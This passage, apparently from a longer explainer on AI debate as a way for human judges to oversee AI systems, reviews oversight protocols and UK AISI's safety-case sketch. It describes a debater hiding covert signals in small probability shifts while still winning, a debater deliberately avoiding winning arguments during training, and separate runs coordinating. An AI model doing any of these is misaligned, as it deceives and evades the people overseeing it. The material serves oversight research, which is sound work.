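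These guarantees hold only if at least one debater plays honestly. They don't protect a judge facing two dishonest debaters, and we need oversight most when we don't know whether we can trust any of the systems.

Chen, Kalai and Xi showed that a judge needs only one untrusted system if the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the human's answers change. A false result then requires many false answers, so a few random checks will probably catch one of them, as with the earlier argument that could fail only if 100 of its 1,000 steps were bad.

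Guan and colleagues make this more efficient by returning the AI to a saved state after each question, so that its answers can't depend on the judge's earlier questions. In their largest test, a small image classifier stood in for the human. The judge consulted it about 76 times to check a computation that would have needed 67 million consultations.

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, require whoever answers the computation's questions to attach an unforgeable digital signature to each answer. The method needs neither robustness nor an honest opponent, and it covers every computation that uses an oracle, including unstable ones. If the oracle is a person, however, she has to answer every question in the computation and sign each answer, so the method saves work for whoever checks the result but not for her.

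### Correct verdicts with other effects

A debate can end in the right verdict and still influence the judge in unintended ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many true arguments may win the same debate. A debater can choose among them to pursue another aim, such as changing what the judge believes about a different subject.

They demonstrate this with the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states probabilities. For *K* = 1, the judge rules against her only if the estimate from human answers differs from her number by at least 1/600. If the true probability is 0.750, she can state 0.751 to send one signal and 0.749 to send another. Each signal carries very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Alice still wins because no single statement is wrong enough to count against her.

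Holland and colleagues propose that Bob should also look for small errors that persist over many rounds. This narrows the range of biases that Alice can use without being caught, but requires more work from the judge. Their measure covers the information in the transcript, whether or not the judge notices or understands it, so the result doesn't show that such signals would change a person's mind.

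With human judges, the more serious concern is probably that debaters can choose which true things to say and in what order. The judge in the cemetery example reached opposite verdicts depending on which of two true arguments she heard first. Under the theorems, a verdict is correct if it agrees with the human-judgment oracle, but they don't protect how the judge forms her later judgments.

### What a safety case would still have to assume

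A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, UK AISI sketched one for an AI that runs inside an offline data centre and does research on AI systems. It works for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

The sketch defines an ideal process, *M*, which expands every possible argument and counterargument and asks simulated human judges about every path. Running it would take more computation than anyone has. The safety case has to show that trained debaters give the same answers as *M* or a slightly altered version of it, and that those answers are mostly true. *M* has the same role as HCH in older work, except that AI systems supply the arguments and the human model supplies only the verdicts.

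Even the full tree could approve a false conclusion if an argument switches between two meanings of a word, as in the iceberg debate. Cross-examination can expose such a switch, but prover-estimator debate has no check for it.

The human input must also be good enough, meaning that people are not systematically wrong too often about the questions that debates reach and that the simulated judges match real people closely. UK AISI expects this to be one of the hardest parts. The sketch restricts the system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, leaving out questions that involve value judgments. It therefore provides no argument for trusting debate where a judge's reflective verdict may be the only standard.

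Another assumption is that debaters *explore* adequately during training. A debater might deliberately avoid certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them. UK AISI suggests several ways to detect this, including the test described earlier, in which Alice is frozen and Bob is trained to beat her, but says that nobody yet knows how to get reliable guarantees.

Finally, the *stakes* of each decision have to be low. A theorem may limit how often the system errs, but the remaining errors could come at the worst moments. Suppose each action has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being an error, and a run has 500 actions. If one error is enough to cause a disaster, the chance of disaster is 39%. If it takes ten errors, the chance is less than one in a billion. The developers also have to keep training the system while they use it, so that its error rate doesn't rise, and they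 have to prevent separate runs from coordinating.

The sketch also left the evidence for stability blank. UK AISI concluded that the overall argument wasn't strong with the techniques available in 2025. The later protocols give firmer guarantees when arguments are stable, but they don't show which real questions have stable arguments.

### Arguments in which every step matters

Stability fails when a conclusion depends on every part of a long argument. One false step ruins a mathematical proof, and one costly mistake refutes the claim that a contract has none. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions. A narrow majority is also unstable. If only 50 of 99 papers support a claim, ρ is 50.

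| Question | What the answer depends on | What current protocols can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Do most trials favour the drug? | A clear majority of many trials | A check of a small part of the evidence |
| Does a short contract contain a harmful clause? | Every clause | A single human check, if the debaters can examine every clause and people judge clauses consistently |
| Is this formal proof valid? | Every step | No debate needed, because a proof assistant can check it |
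| Will a plan work if thousands of uncertain steps must all succeed? | Every step | Nothing, if the full argument is too long to write out |
| Is this molecule promising, according to an AI that can't say why? | Patterns learned from many examples | Nothing |

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests a hopeful division of work, in which debaters prove precise mathematical subclaims in a form that a computer can check and use debate for uncertain evidence such as experimental results. The fourth row falls between the two, because its steps need human judgment but each one is essential. Many philosophical arguments are probably similar, because they rest on premises that people can judge only roughly, and the conclusion no longer follows if one premise is false.

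Alice can sometimes repair an unstable argument. She needs only one stable decomposition, so she could support a doubtful step with three separate arguments and require only that two succeed. If all three are sound, ρ is 1.5 for that step. But not every step has three separate arguments, and if they all rely on the same evidence, a single mistake could defeat all three.

Writing the argument out in full doesn't always help either. If people's judgments vary and a conclusion depends on 1,000 of them being right, *K* is around 1,000, and the number of human judgments that doubly-efficient debate needs grows with *K*². Having people check every step would take fewer judgments. On such a question, both debaters may know that Alice is right, but she will still lose under the rules for unstable arguments.
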